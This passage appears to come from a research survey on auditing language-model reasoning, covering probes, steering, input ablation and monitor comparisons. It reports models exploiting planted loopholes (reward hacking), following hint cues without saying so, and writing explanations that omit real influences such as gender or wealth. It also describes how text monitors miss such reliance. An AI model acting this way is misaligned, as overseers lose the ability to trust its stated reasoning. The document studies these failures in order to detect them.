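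Cox and colleagues used a simple probe on a single token, but when Boppana and colleagues tried this, their probe reached only 31.9% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing. This is probably because Cox and colleagues always read the same position, while Boppana and colleagues needed one probe to work anywhere in a long chain of thought. Most tokens in a long text apparently don't carry the answer in a form that a simple probe can read, so the probe has to learn which ones do.

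### Backtracking and changes in confidence

When a model writes "Wait" or "Actually", it may be reconsidering its answer or only imitating the style of someone who is. To find out which, Boppana and colleagues separated DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses by the probe's confidence. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. These responses contained 0.020 changes of course per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Outright backtracking alone occurred 0.001 times per step, compared with 0.003 in the others.

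Changes of course are thus about twice as common when the answer is less settled, and GPT-OSS showed a similar difference. A twofold difference doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that these changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction.

The timing of written reconsiderations is also unreliable. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to write one within ten steps of a sharp shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. The pattern did not hold on GPQA, and the results changed substantially with the window size and the threshold for a shift. An auditor can take frequent backtracking as a sign of uncertainty, but can't assume that a particular "Wait" marks when the answer changed.

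In one case, the text and the probe did change together. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in option B reached 90%. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to option C.

### Is late disclosure unfaithful?

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" if the model keeps writing as though it were working out an answer that the probe can already predict with confidence. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% before the reasoning began and stayed there throughout.

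The text was misleading about how settled the answer was, but a late explanation can still be faithful. A doctor who recognises a rash at a glance can then describe its shape and colour, and those may be the features that led to the diagnosis. If DeepSeek-R1's early answer came from a stored definition and its text later gave that definition, the text identified the right cause. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a shorter account of the study from the interpretability company where most of the researchers work, says that they do not mean to ascribe deception to models. Training rewards correct answers, so the text only needs to be useful to the model.

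Written reasoning can also change an early answer, even when the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it. When Cox and colleagues replaced their models' reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But substituting misleading reasoning on the anachronism task changed more than half of every model's answers.

Being able to predict a model's answer early in its reasoning is good evidence of when the answer formed, but weak evidence of why. The model may have known the answer or copied it from a metadata tag.

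### Using early answers to find shortcuts

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use forced answers to separate those two possibilities on tasks that should take work. They reason that models exploit a loophole when it is easier than solving the problem, so a model that uses one should be able to give the rewarded answer unusually early, however much reasoning it writes.

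TRACE cuts a response off at several points, forces the model to give answers at each point and records their average reward. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning used. Suppose the cuts fall at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn average rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an area of 0.975. A model that solves the problem might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which gives 0.275. TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the model's average score before training.

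The researchers trained models from the Qwen2.5 family on tasks with planted loopholes. In one mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. To find out which responses depended on it, they gave the model a wrong number and checked whether it then failed. They compared TRACE with text monitors using the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of real cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

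On mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1 for a three-billion-parameter model, while a 72-billion-parameter text monitor levelled off at about 0.7. On programming problems with a leaked solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the text monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also helped identify an unknown loophole. When the researchers grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, it found the leaked problem number, which grouping by the text monitor's verdicts didn't reveal.

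These are strong results for hidden shortcuts in tasks that need real work. But an honest model would also score highly on an easy recall question, because it could answer correctly at once. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the method to problems that need reasoning, and warn that multiple-choice questions are a poor fit because models can guess from the options. Scores also rise if a model solves a problem honestly and then keeps writing. If the model already used the loophole before training, the threshold will be too high, so an auditor needs comparable problems without the loophole to establish a normal score.

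### Stated and internal confidence

A model's stated confidence is the number or phrase it writes when asked how sure it is. Its output probability is the probability it gives to the words of its answer. Probe confidence is the probability that a trained readout computes from the model's activations, and its meaning depends on the labels used to train the probe. In *Reasoning Theater*, a probe reading of 90% for an answer option means that the model will probably end on that option, even if it is wrong.

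A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from other measures of its confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier results in which models with three to nine billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Probes on the same questions separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a prompt's tone can raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's output probabilities.

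Stated confidence still carries some information that output probability misses. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models the option of declining to answer factual questions. Stated confidence was worse than output probability at separating right from wrong answers, but it improved predictions of when a model would decline.

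Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced where stated confidence comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They found that the model evaluates its answer at about the time it produces it, stores the result at the line break that follows, and retrieves it when asked how confident it is, so the stated confidence is not simply made up at that point. But their main experiments used short answers without written reasoning, so they don't show whether stated confidence reflects the quality of written reasoning.

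Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested this in vision-language models and found that it mostly doesn't. They compared Qwen3-VL models with versions trained further to state better-calibrated confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence can't show which answers are wrong.

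The researchers measured how much stated confidence rose when a model could attend to its own reasoning, compared with when they blocked it. They also planted single errors in descriptions of the image, in the reasoning or in the answer, and measured how much more confidence the model gave to the sound versions. Confidence runs from 0 to 1 in these averages over ten benchmarks:

| Measure | 4B original | 4B calibrated | 8B original | 8B calibrated |
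|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC for right and wrong answers | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.561 | 0.768 |
| Rise in confidence when reasoning is visible | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| Extra confidence for sound versions | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

Calibration training made stated confidence much better at identifying wrong answers, but no more sensitive to the reasoning. The models may instead have learned to recognise which questions they tend to get wrong. Yang and colleagues call the negative values "anti-grounding", but changes of less than 0.02 are better described as almost no response.

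The models' own expressions of doubt made little difference to their measured confidence either. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 22.5% of responses from the original 4B model and 57.2% from the calibrated one. The researchers measured confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence containing it. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the calibrated one, and it showed no general tendency to fall.

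The study covers small models and mostly mathematical questions. Within those limits, its results are a strong reason not to treat high stated confidence as evidence that a model's reasoning is sound.

### Present but not used

The main objection to probes is that they can detect information in a model's activations that the model did not use.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel and colleagues wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted errors in earlier answers, such as adding instead of multiplying. Across five model set-ups, the best probes detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997. But on the problems with errors, the same probes' scores were no better than guessing at predicting which errors would spoil an answer that the model otherwise got right, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53. Stated confidence did not help either, because it clustered at the two ends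 of the scale and answers at both ends were wrong about equally often.

The result shows that detecting an error is different from predicting its consequences. The activations may still contain information about those consequences, because the researchers trained the probes only to detect errors. Also, without planted errors, four of the five set-ups solved just 23–31% of the problems and the fifth solved 12.8%, so there were few correct answers that a planted error could change.

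The detection result needs careful interpretation because much of the difference between the two kinds of problem was visible in the words and digits. A mean-pooled probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it. Probes trained on four types of error still detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, so they had not simply memorised each type.

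Control tasks address one part of the objection, that the probe may have learned to do the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word an arbitrary label that stays the same in training and testing. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

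selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 90% accuracy is little evidence about the model. Boppana and colleagues ran a weaker control, in which they trained their attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.2%, compared with 88.0% after training on the real labels. But nothing a probe learns from random labels could help it on new questions, so even a probe that could solve the questions itself would have scored near chance.

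A good control tests for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought would help a model solve a task when copied into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was 0.28 higher than the control probes' in a Llama model and 0.26 higher in a Qwen model.

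However high its selectivity, a probe can't show that the model used the information. That requires changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. One method is steering. Researchers average the activations for two kinds of case, take the difference as a direction *v*, and add a multiple of it to the hidden state as the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied this to a model's decision whether to call an external tool. For two reasoning models, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 before the reasoning began. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and whether the steering pushed toward or away from a tool call. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

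The written reasoning often defended the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", one model originally explained that it could not play music because it only had a tool for setting the volume. After steering, it argued that the user might want the volume changed, and set it to 100. In the experiments by Cox and colleagues, one steered model supported a wrong answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

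These results are good evidence that the directions can affect a decision, but weaker evidence that an early decision caused the original answer. Both teams kept steering while the model wrote, so they may have pushed the final answer directly. The interpretation also depends on how researchers built the direction. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence and cut the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. But they built the direction by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in declining, so it may partly represent the choice to decline.

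Swapping activations between answers gives more specific evidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues replaced the activations at the line break after a high-confidence answer with those from the same place after a low-confidence answer. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Simple disruption can't explain the fall, because swaps between two high-confidence answers had a smaller effect and swaps one token later had no systematic effect.

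A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. Cox and colleagues could predict the answers of a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, to some extent, but could hardly change them by steering. The model may not have used the information that made its answers predictable, or may have used it in a form that the steering didn't reach. According to *ChainSearch* (2026), the direction a probe finds may not be the best one for steering, even if it plays a part in the model's reasoning.

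## What does removing or changing an input reveal?

Changing an input can show that it affected the answer, which neither attention weights nor probes can establish on their own. The auditor runs the model on the original input and on a copy that differs in one factor. If the answers change by more than they normally vary between runs, the factor influenced them. The auditor can then compare this result with the written reasoning:

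| | Changing the factor moves the answer | Changing the factor does not move the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The reasoning gives the factor as a reason** | The reasoning passes the test | The factor may not have mattered, or other information may have made up for its absence |
| **The reasoning leaves the factor out** | The reasoning omits an influence | The reasoning passes the test |

### Running the test

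The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a factor. It can be one that the reasoning cites, or one that it leaves out but that could plausibly matter, such as an applicant's gender.
2. Edit that factor and leave the rest of the input alone.
3. Run the model several times on each version, starting before the reasoning. If the old reasoning stays in place, it may still contain the information that the auditor removed.
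4. Estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance.
5. Compare the remaining effect with how often the reasoning gives the factor as a reason.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application in 21 of 30 runs, and in 12 of 30 after the auditor removes the postcode. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 54. With only ten runs of each version, the same rates would give an interval of about −12 to 72, which includes zero. Testing many factors also produces false alarms, because at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 factors with no influence will seem to have one.

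Some researchers avoid random variation by always taking the model's most probable output. But a trivial edit can still change a close decision, so they need a control edit for comparison. *SELD* (2026), a study of methods for shortening documents, compares deleting a key sentence with deleting a control sentence of the same length.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated the whole procedure in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum, and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The calculation had not changed,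 so the names must have misled the model.

An investigation costs about one or two dollars, which makes it more practical to look for influences that nobody planted. But the agent still has to think of the right edit.

To build a test set from these experiments, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by 15 or less. They excluded edits in between. If a behaviour occurs half the time and each version is run 30 times, chance produces a gap of more than 15 points in about a quarter of comparisons, but almost never produces a gap of 50. They also excluded edits that changed several things at once, and behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a small rewording.

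### Stated and measured importance

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) scored how closely a model's stated reasoning matched the effect of each input on its answers. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and write versions of the question that removed or swapped each one. They then collected 50 responses to every version.

The causal effect (CE) of a concept is how far the edits move the model's answers, averaged over the *n* edits:

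CE = (1/n) Σ D(P(answer | edited question) ‖ P(answer | original question))

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of the model's explanations, across the original and edited questions, that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across all the concepts in a question. It is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that mattered, and negative if they mostly cite those that mattered least.

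In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the two candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. With these percentages, the formula gives gender a CE of 0.42. Its EE is zero because the explanations cited age, skills and personality but never mentioned gender.

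Fifty responses give only a rough estimate of each effect. Matton and colleagues therefore fitted one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. This reduces noise, but it can also pull the estimate for an unusual question towards the average.

The main test used 30 questions designed to bring out social bias. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model must say who is incompetent or that the answer is undetermined.

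| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE / EE | GPT-4o: CE / EE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: CE / EE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| **Faithfulness** | **0.72** | **−0.34** | **0.45** |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which barely mattered, and never their wealth, which mattered most. GPT-3.5 has a high score even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, so an auditor should look at the separate effects as well as the correlation. Claude's score means little here because all three of its effects round to 0.03, leaving almost no variation to correlate.

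Removing the men's wealth and swapping it revealed different influences on the models' answers. All three models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and the GPT models explained that it was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered training against stereotyping. Swapping the men's wealth instead revealed a bias in GPT-3.5, which became more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was the rich one.

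Over all 30 questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. This ranking is not reliable because the 90% intervals overlap so much (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). Scores on 30 medical exam questions were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one of these questions, a patient collapsed at cheerleading practice and then refused food. Removing the words "alert and oriented" changed Claude's most frequent answer from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. Its explanations never mentioned her mental state, but always mentioned her vital signs, which affected its answers much less.

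All three models are old, and the samples are small. The individual cases are stronger evidence than the averages because the researchers checked each case's edits by hand.

### Asking models what an input contributed

An auditor could also ask the model whether an input mattered, and then test its claim. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) did this in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* with ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model had two inputs, such as a film's poster and plot summary, the researchers asked what it would have answered from each one alone. When it had only one, they asked what it would answer with both. They then ran the model on those inputs to check its predictions.

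The models greatly underestimated how often supplying the missing input would change the answer. On film genres, it changed the answer in 70.1% of cases for the median combination of model and condition. The median predicted rate of change was at most 9.6% on every task. The actual rate was higher than the predicted rate in 78 of 80 combinations, and no answers changed in the other two.

When given both inputs, the models also overstated how often either one alone would lead to the same answer. In 38% of film-task cases, neither the poster nor the summary alone reproduced the answer given with both, but the models' claims implied this in only 14.3%.

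Some of the gap probably comes from the method. An answer in the film task is a set of genres, so adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change. The claims and the actual answers also came from different prompts, and the prompt for the claims included a statement that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. The researchers tried four other wordings on two models. The wording without this statement raised the median predicted rate of change on films from 10.3% to 32.0%. Actual changes still exceeded predicted ones in 52 of 64 combinations across the four wordings. A model's claim that it had enough information is therefore weak evidence that a missing input would not have mattered.

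### Changing the visual part of the reasoning

Some vision-language models zoom in on an image while they reason. Each enlarged crop becomes part of the input for later steps, so the reasoning contains pictures as well as text. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, altered the two parts separately and measured the change in accuracy:

textual effect = accuracy with altered text − accuracy with original text

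visual effect = accuracy with altered crops − accuracy with original crops

To alter the text, they had GPT-4o insert a mistake. To alter a crop, they replaced it with one from a different part of the image. They tested two existing models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, and one they had trained themselves, on questions about small details in large images. The effects are in percentage points:

| Model | V* Bench: text / crops | HR-Bench 4K: text / crops | HR-Bench 8K: text / crops |
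|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 / −1.1 | −13.3 / −0.8 | −9.0 / +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 / −1.6 | −4.5 / −0.1 | −3.2 / −0.6 |
| Newly trained model | −17.8 / −3.7 | −17.8 / −0.6 | −16.9 / −1.7 |

Every textual effect in the table is statistically significant, but the only significant visual effect is the newly trained model's on V* Bench (p = 0.016). Liu and colleagues conclude that existing models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning.

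This conclusion holds only for the crops, not for the image as a whole. The full image stayed in the input throughout, so a model with a useless crop could still read the answer from the original. Many crops also lacked the evidence before they were replaced, so replacing them should change very little. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, could answer only 59% of the V* Bench questions from DeepEyes's crops alone, while DeepEyes itself got 89% right.

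The text edits were also stronger, because the mistakes pointed to a particular wrong option, while the wrong crops only left out the right information. A fairer comparison would use a crop that appeared to support a wrong answer.

Gains and losses in accuracy can also partly cancel out in an average. On HR-Bench 4K, altering the newly trained model's crops lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on questions about single objects but raised it by 1.0 point on questions about several, for an average change of −0.6 points. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted how many answers switched in each direction.

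Training rewarded the new model for small crops that were enough to answer the question. This made its crops more informative, and GPT-4o answered correctly from 76% of them on V* Bench. There is also some evidence that the new model's answers depended on its crops, since altering them significantly lowered its accuracy on V* Bench and on the single-object questions in both versions of HR-Bench, though only by about 2 to 4 points.

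### Checking each step against the image

Auditors can also check whether a model's visual reasoning describes the image correctly. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to label each sentence as perception, which describes the image, or reasoning, which draws conclusions. The second model then compared the perception sentences with the image. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of these sentences that are wrong.

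The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed closely with people about which sentences were perception (a correlation of 0.93) and less closely about which were wrong (0.69).

The researchers also used a detector to find the first wrong description in a response and had the model rewrite it before continuing. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, the unfaithful perception rate of ThinkLite-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, fell from 8.4% to 1.7% on MMVP, a test of visual perception, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, the rate fell to 2.1% but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so correcting the descriptions did not reliably make the answers more accurate.

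This method removes no input, so it measures whether the descriptions are accurate but not whether they influenced the answer. A model can describe a diagram perfectly and then choose an option because of a hint in the prompt. The method is still useful before an ablation because it separates perception errors from later ones and identifies the descriptions an auditor should test.

### Text cues that conflict with the image

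*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals that it followed a text cue instead of an image. The researchers used geometry and other mathematics problems in which the image contained the whole question, and added a sentence suggesting a wrong answer, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." The cue was the only relevant text, so any move towards the suggested answer showed reliance on text.

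They tested four models: two ordinary ones from the Qwen2.5-VL family and two Qwen3-VL models with special training in reasoning. Each model answered every question ten times with the cue and ten times without it. The researchers kept only questions that the model got right more than half the time without the cue. The total effect is

TE = P(suggested answer | cue) − P(suggested answer | no cue)

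If a model chooses B in one of ten runs without the cue and in six of ten with it, the total effect is 0.5. Subtracting the first rate removes the cases in which the model would have chosen B anyway. Every cue except one disguised as a line of debugging output had a consistent effect on all four models. The professor's opinion had more influence than the user's.

A text monitor then read the reasoning under two conditions. In the first, it was told that there might have been a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the second, it was told nothing about hints and judged whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image. The second condition is closer to ordinary auditing, in which nobody knows what cue to look for.

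The ordinary models mentioned the cue less often, but their short reasoning tended to conflict visibly with the image, which exposed them in the second condition. The reasoning-trained models mentioned the cue more often, which helped the monitor checking for it, but the other monitor often mistook their reasoning for genuine analysis of the image.

In an invented example of this, a diagram shows a triangle with angles of 50° and 60°, so the third is 70°, but the cue suggests 80°. A short response might read "The angles are 50° and 60°, so the answer is 80°", which is obviously wrong. A longer response could describe the triangle's sides and labels, misread the 60° angle as 50°, and subtract 100° from 180° to get 80°. Almost every sentence is about the diagram, and the arithmetic is right. Even if the response mentions the professor, it may do so only to confirm a result it seems to have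 worked out from the image. The only sign of the problem is the misread angle, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

Committing to an answer early may make this worse. In a separate analysis of 18 models that used no planted cues, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found that later reasoning steps more often reinforced an early answer than revised it. If a cue sets that early answer, the rest of the text may mostly justify it, although they did not test this directly.

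A different monitor, InternVL3-38B, did worse at identifying reliance on text. GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the original monitor in a smaller check, so a stronger monitor may not solve the problem. The ablation worked regardless of how the reasoning was written. In this set-up, an auditor who did not know the cue could have found its influence by deleting all the text outside the image. Most real prompts contain text that the model needs, so the auditor would have to choose more carefully what to delete.

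### When two inputs each suffice

The main trap in ablation is redundancy. Suppose a bank statement and a credit report both show that a loan applicant missed several repayments, and a model rejects the application because of them. The auditor removes the documents one at a time and then together:

| Bank statement | Credit report | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 90% |
| Removed | Present | 90% |
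| Present | Removed | 90% |
| Removed | Removed | 20% |

Removing either document alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the rejection rate by 70 percentage points. An auditor who removed only one document at a time would wrongly conclude that the missed repayments did not matter and that reasoning that cited them was unfaithful. Similarly, removing one news article from a forecaster's prompt may not change the forecast if another article reports the same event.

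One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the auditor could remove the inputs. Removing either document has an effect of 0 if it is removed first and 70 points if it is removed second, so each gets 35. But neither the table nor the Shapley value shows which document the model used in the original run. It may have combined them, or it may have used only one and would have used the other if the first had been missing.

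Removing an input may have little effect if the model can infer it from other details, which is probably what happened in the cheerleading question. Claude's explanations always cited the patient's anorexia, but removing the statement that she was anorexic had a causal effect (CE) of only 0.04. Matton and colleagues suggest that Claude could still infer the anorexia from her refusal of meals and her claim to be fat. The low CE is therefore poor evidence that the explanations were wrong.

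A passage's leave-one-out score is the drop in the answer's probability when the auditor removes that passage. It can reveal effects too small to change the answer, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the probability may barely move either. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) compared leave-one-out scores with an estimator that predicts them from attention weights, much as Kang and colleagues did for image regions. When a single passage could substantially change the model's prediction, the two were about equally good at finding the evidence people marked. Leave-one-out did worse in other cases, including documents with duplicate evidence.

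A model can also use information from training to replace what the auditor removes. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether ablation could show if a model took a claim from the supplied documents or remembered it. Across six models, removing one passage gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67. Removing all the documents raised this to only 0.62 to 0.75. In 63–78% of pairs in *SELD*, neither deleting a key sentence nor deleting its control changed the answer.

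Joint removal works best when the auditor can group inputs by meaning, for example by deleting every mention of missed repayments. Trying all combinations quickly becomes impractical. Ten factors have 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations in all, so testing each combination 30 times would take more than 30,000 runs. The auditor can also test each input alone, as Javadov and colleagues did, to see whether it is enough to reproduce the answer.

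According to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), repeated passages can also receive too much total credit because each copy gets its own removal score. Removing the question itself also has a huge effect, simply because the model no longer has a question to answer.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

An edit can change a model's answer just by making the input unusual. If an auditor covers part of a chest X-ray with a black rectangle and the diagnosis changes, the covered area may have contained the evidence, or the diagnosis may have changed because the model was never trained on X-rays with rectangles on them. Blurring can cause the same problem, and a measure called the Visual Sensitivity Index relies on it.

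*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several remedies. ROAR retrains the model on inputs with the same parts missing, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. This can show whether the missing information is useful for the task, but the retrained model is not the one that made the decision under audit. ROAD instead fills the gaps with plausible content. It also addresses the problem that a mask's shape can reveal what it hides, as when a blank area in the outline of a cat still suggests a cat.

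For text, the usual remedy is to make a realistic replacement, such as changing "man" to "woman", instead of deleting the word. This can also reduce redundancy, because the model may use the new value instead of inferring the old one from context. But the edits need checking. Matton and colleagues inspected 50 of GPT-4o's edits for each of two tasks and found errors in 6% of the edits to social questions and 10% of the edits to medical questions. In one case, GPT-4o removed "man" to hide a patient's gender but left "he" later in the text.

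Even a fluent replacement may not be realistic. If an auditor changes a job applicant's age from 54 to 26 but leaves 30 years of experience in place, the contradiction may affect the model's decision. If the auditor shortens the experience as well, the edit no longer isolates the effect of age. The first edit tests the model's response to the stated age, and the second tests how it would treat a typical younger applicant. *LIBERTy* (2026) found that language models are poor at writing the second kind. Their edits closely matched those of human writers, who also change as little as possible, but did not match the results of changing the factor in a known causal model and updating everything it affects.

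Trying several kinds of edit helps show whether a result depends on one of them. Liu and colleagues repeated their test with random noise in place of the crops, and again with the relevant object masked. On V* Bench, the effects for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner stayed between −1.6 and +0.6 points under all three edits, so the choice of replacement probably doesn't explain why they were small. But all three edits left the full image available. To find out whether the models used the visual evidence at all, the researchers would have to hide it in both the crop and the full image at once.

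## Do these signals catch what text monitors miss?

Nonverbal signals sometimes catch what text monitors miss, at least in small models with planted influences. In most of the published comparisons, a probe detects problems better than a text monitor does. But researchers usually train the probe on labelled examples of what it has to detect, while they give the text monitor only instructions. The probe's higher score may therefore mean that the activations contain information the text lacks, or only that the probe was trained for the task.

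A fair comparison would give both detectors the same labelled examples, test them on the same cases and report false alarms. It also matters whether the aim is to replace the text monitor or add to it. Suppose 100 answers follow a hidden tag, and a text monitor catches 60 of them while a probe catches 50. Replacing the monitor with the probe would mean catching ten fewer. Using both would catch 65 if 45 of the probe's 50 are also among the monitor's 60, but 90 if only 20 are.

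### Removing articles from a forecaster's prompt

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses text, ablation and a probe on the same decisions. Its main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, predicts news events from a few retrieved articles. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right.

The researchers took 354 questions and removed the articles one at a time, for 1,303 removals in total. They ran the model three times on each version and compared the average stated probabilities. To measure the change in the reasoning, they compared its words and character sequences with and without the article, then subtracted the usual difference between repeated runs of the same prompt.

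Of these removals, 460 moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it usually did between runs. Across all the removals, the rank correlation between the sizes of the forecast shift and the text change was only 0.22.

The probe estimated whether the model's answer would be right. Its estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107 silent cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

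The researchers also ran the opposite test, adding one misleading article to each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it in 81.2% of questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it in 14.7%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it in only 12 questions (2.5%). That count is lenient, because a question counted as disclosed if the model mentioned the article in at least one of three runs. Counting each run separately, the model failed to mention the article in 3.8% of the runs in which it adopted the evidence.

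Across removals and additions together, the correlation between the probe's shift and the forecast's shift was 0.57, and the two shifts went in the same direction in 83.6% of cases.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than "lie detector", Sarfati and colleagues' term for the probe, because the ablation had already exposed the article's influence. To calculate the probe's shift, an auditor has to run the model with and without the article, and comparing the two forecasts shows the effect directly.

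The probe and the model's stated probability also both measure correctness, not dishonesty. On ordinary forecasts, they were almost equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758). As measures of confidence, they should move together when evidence disappears, whether or not the reasoning mentions the missing evidence.

The main results also don't include a false-alarm rate, such as how often the probe moves when the forecast doesn't. When the researchers paired silent cases with disclosed ones that had almost the same forecast shift, the probe moved less in the silent cases (0.065 on average, compared with 0.088), so a large probe shift doesn't indicate silence. An auditor would still have to read the reasoning to tell which kind of case it was.

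The figures 0.57 and 0.22 can't be compared directly, because 0.57 includes the added articles and 0.22 covers only removals. The 0.22 also comes from a measure of word similarity, not from a text monitor. If one new sentence reverses the argument, a reader will notice, but the similarity score will hardly change.

Some of the 460 shifts may also be noise. If the stated probability normally varied between runs with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, averages of three runs would differ by more than five points in over a third of comparisons, even if the articles had no effect. The researchers found about that share. They say this needs to be ruled out, but their main results don't include a test for it. A probe that reads the same runs could also track these random differences.

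When the researchers forced the larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster to answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of test questions. Letting it reason raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. An article could therefore affect many forecasts before the model writes anything, which may explain why the written reasoning doesn't mention the article's influence.

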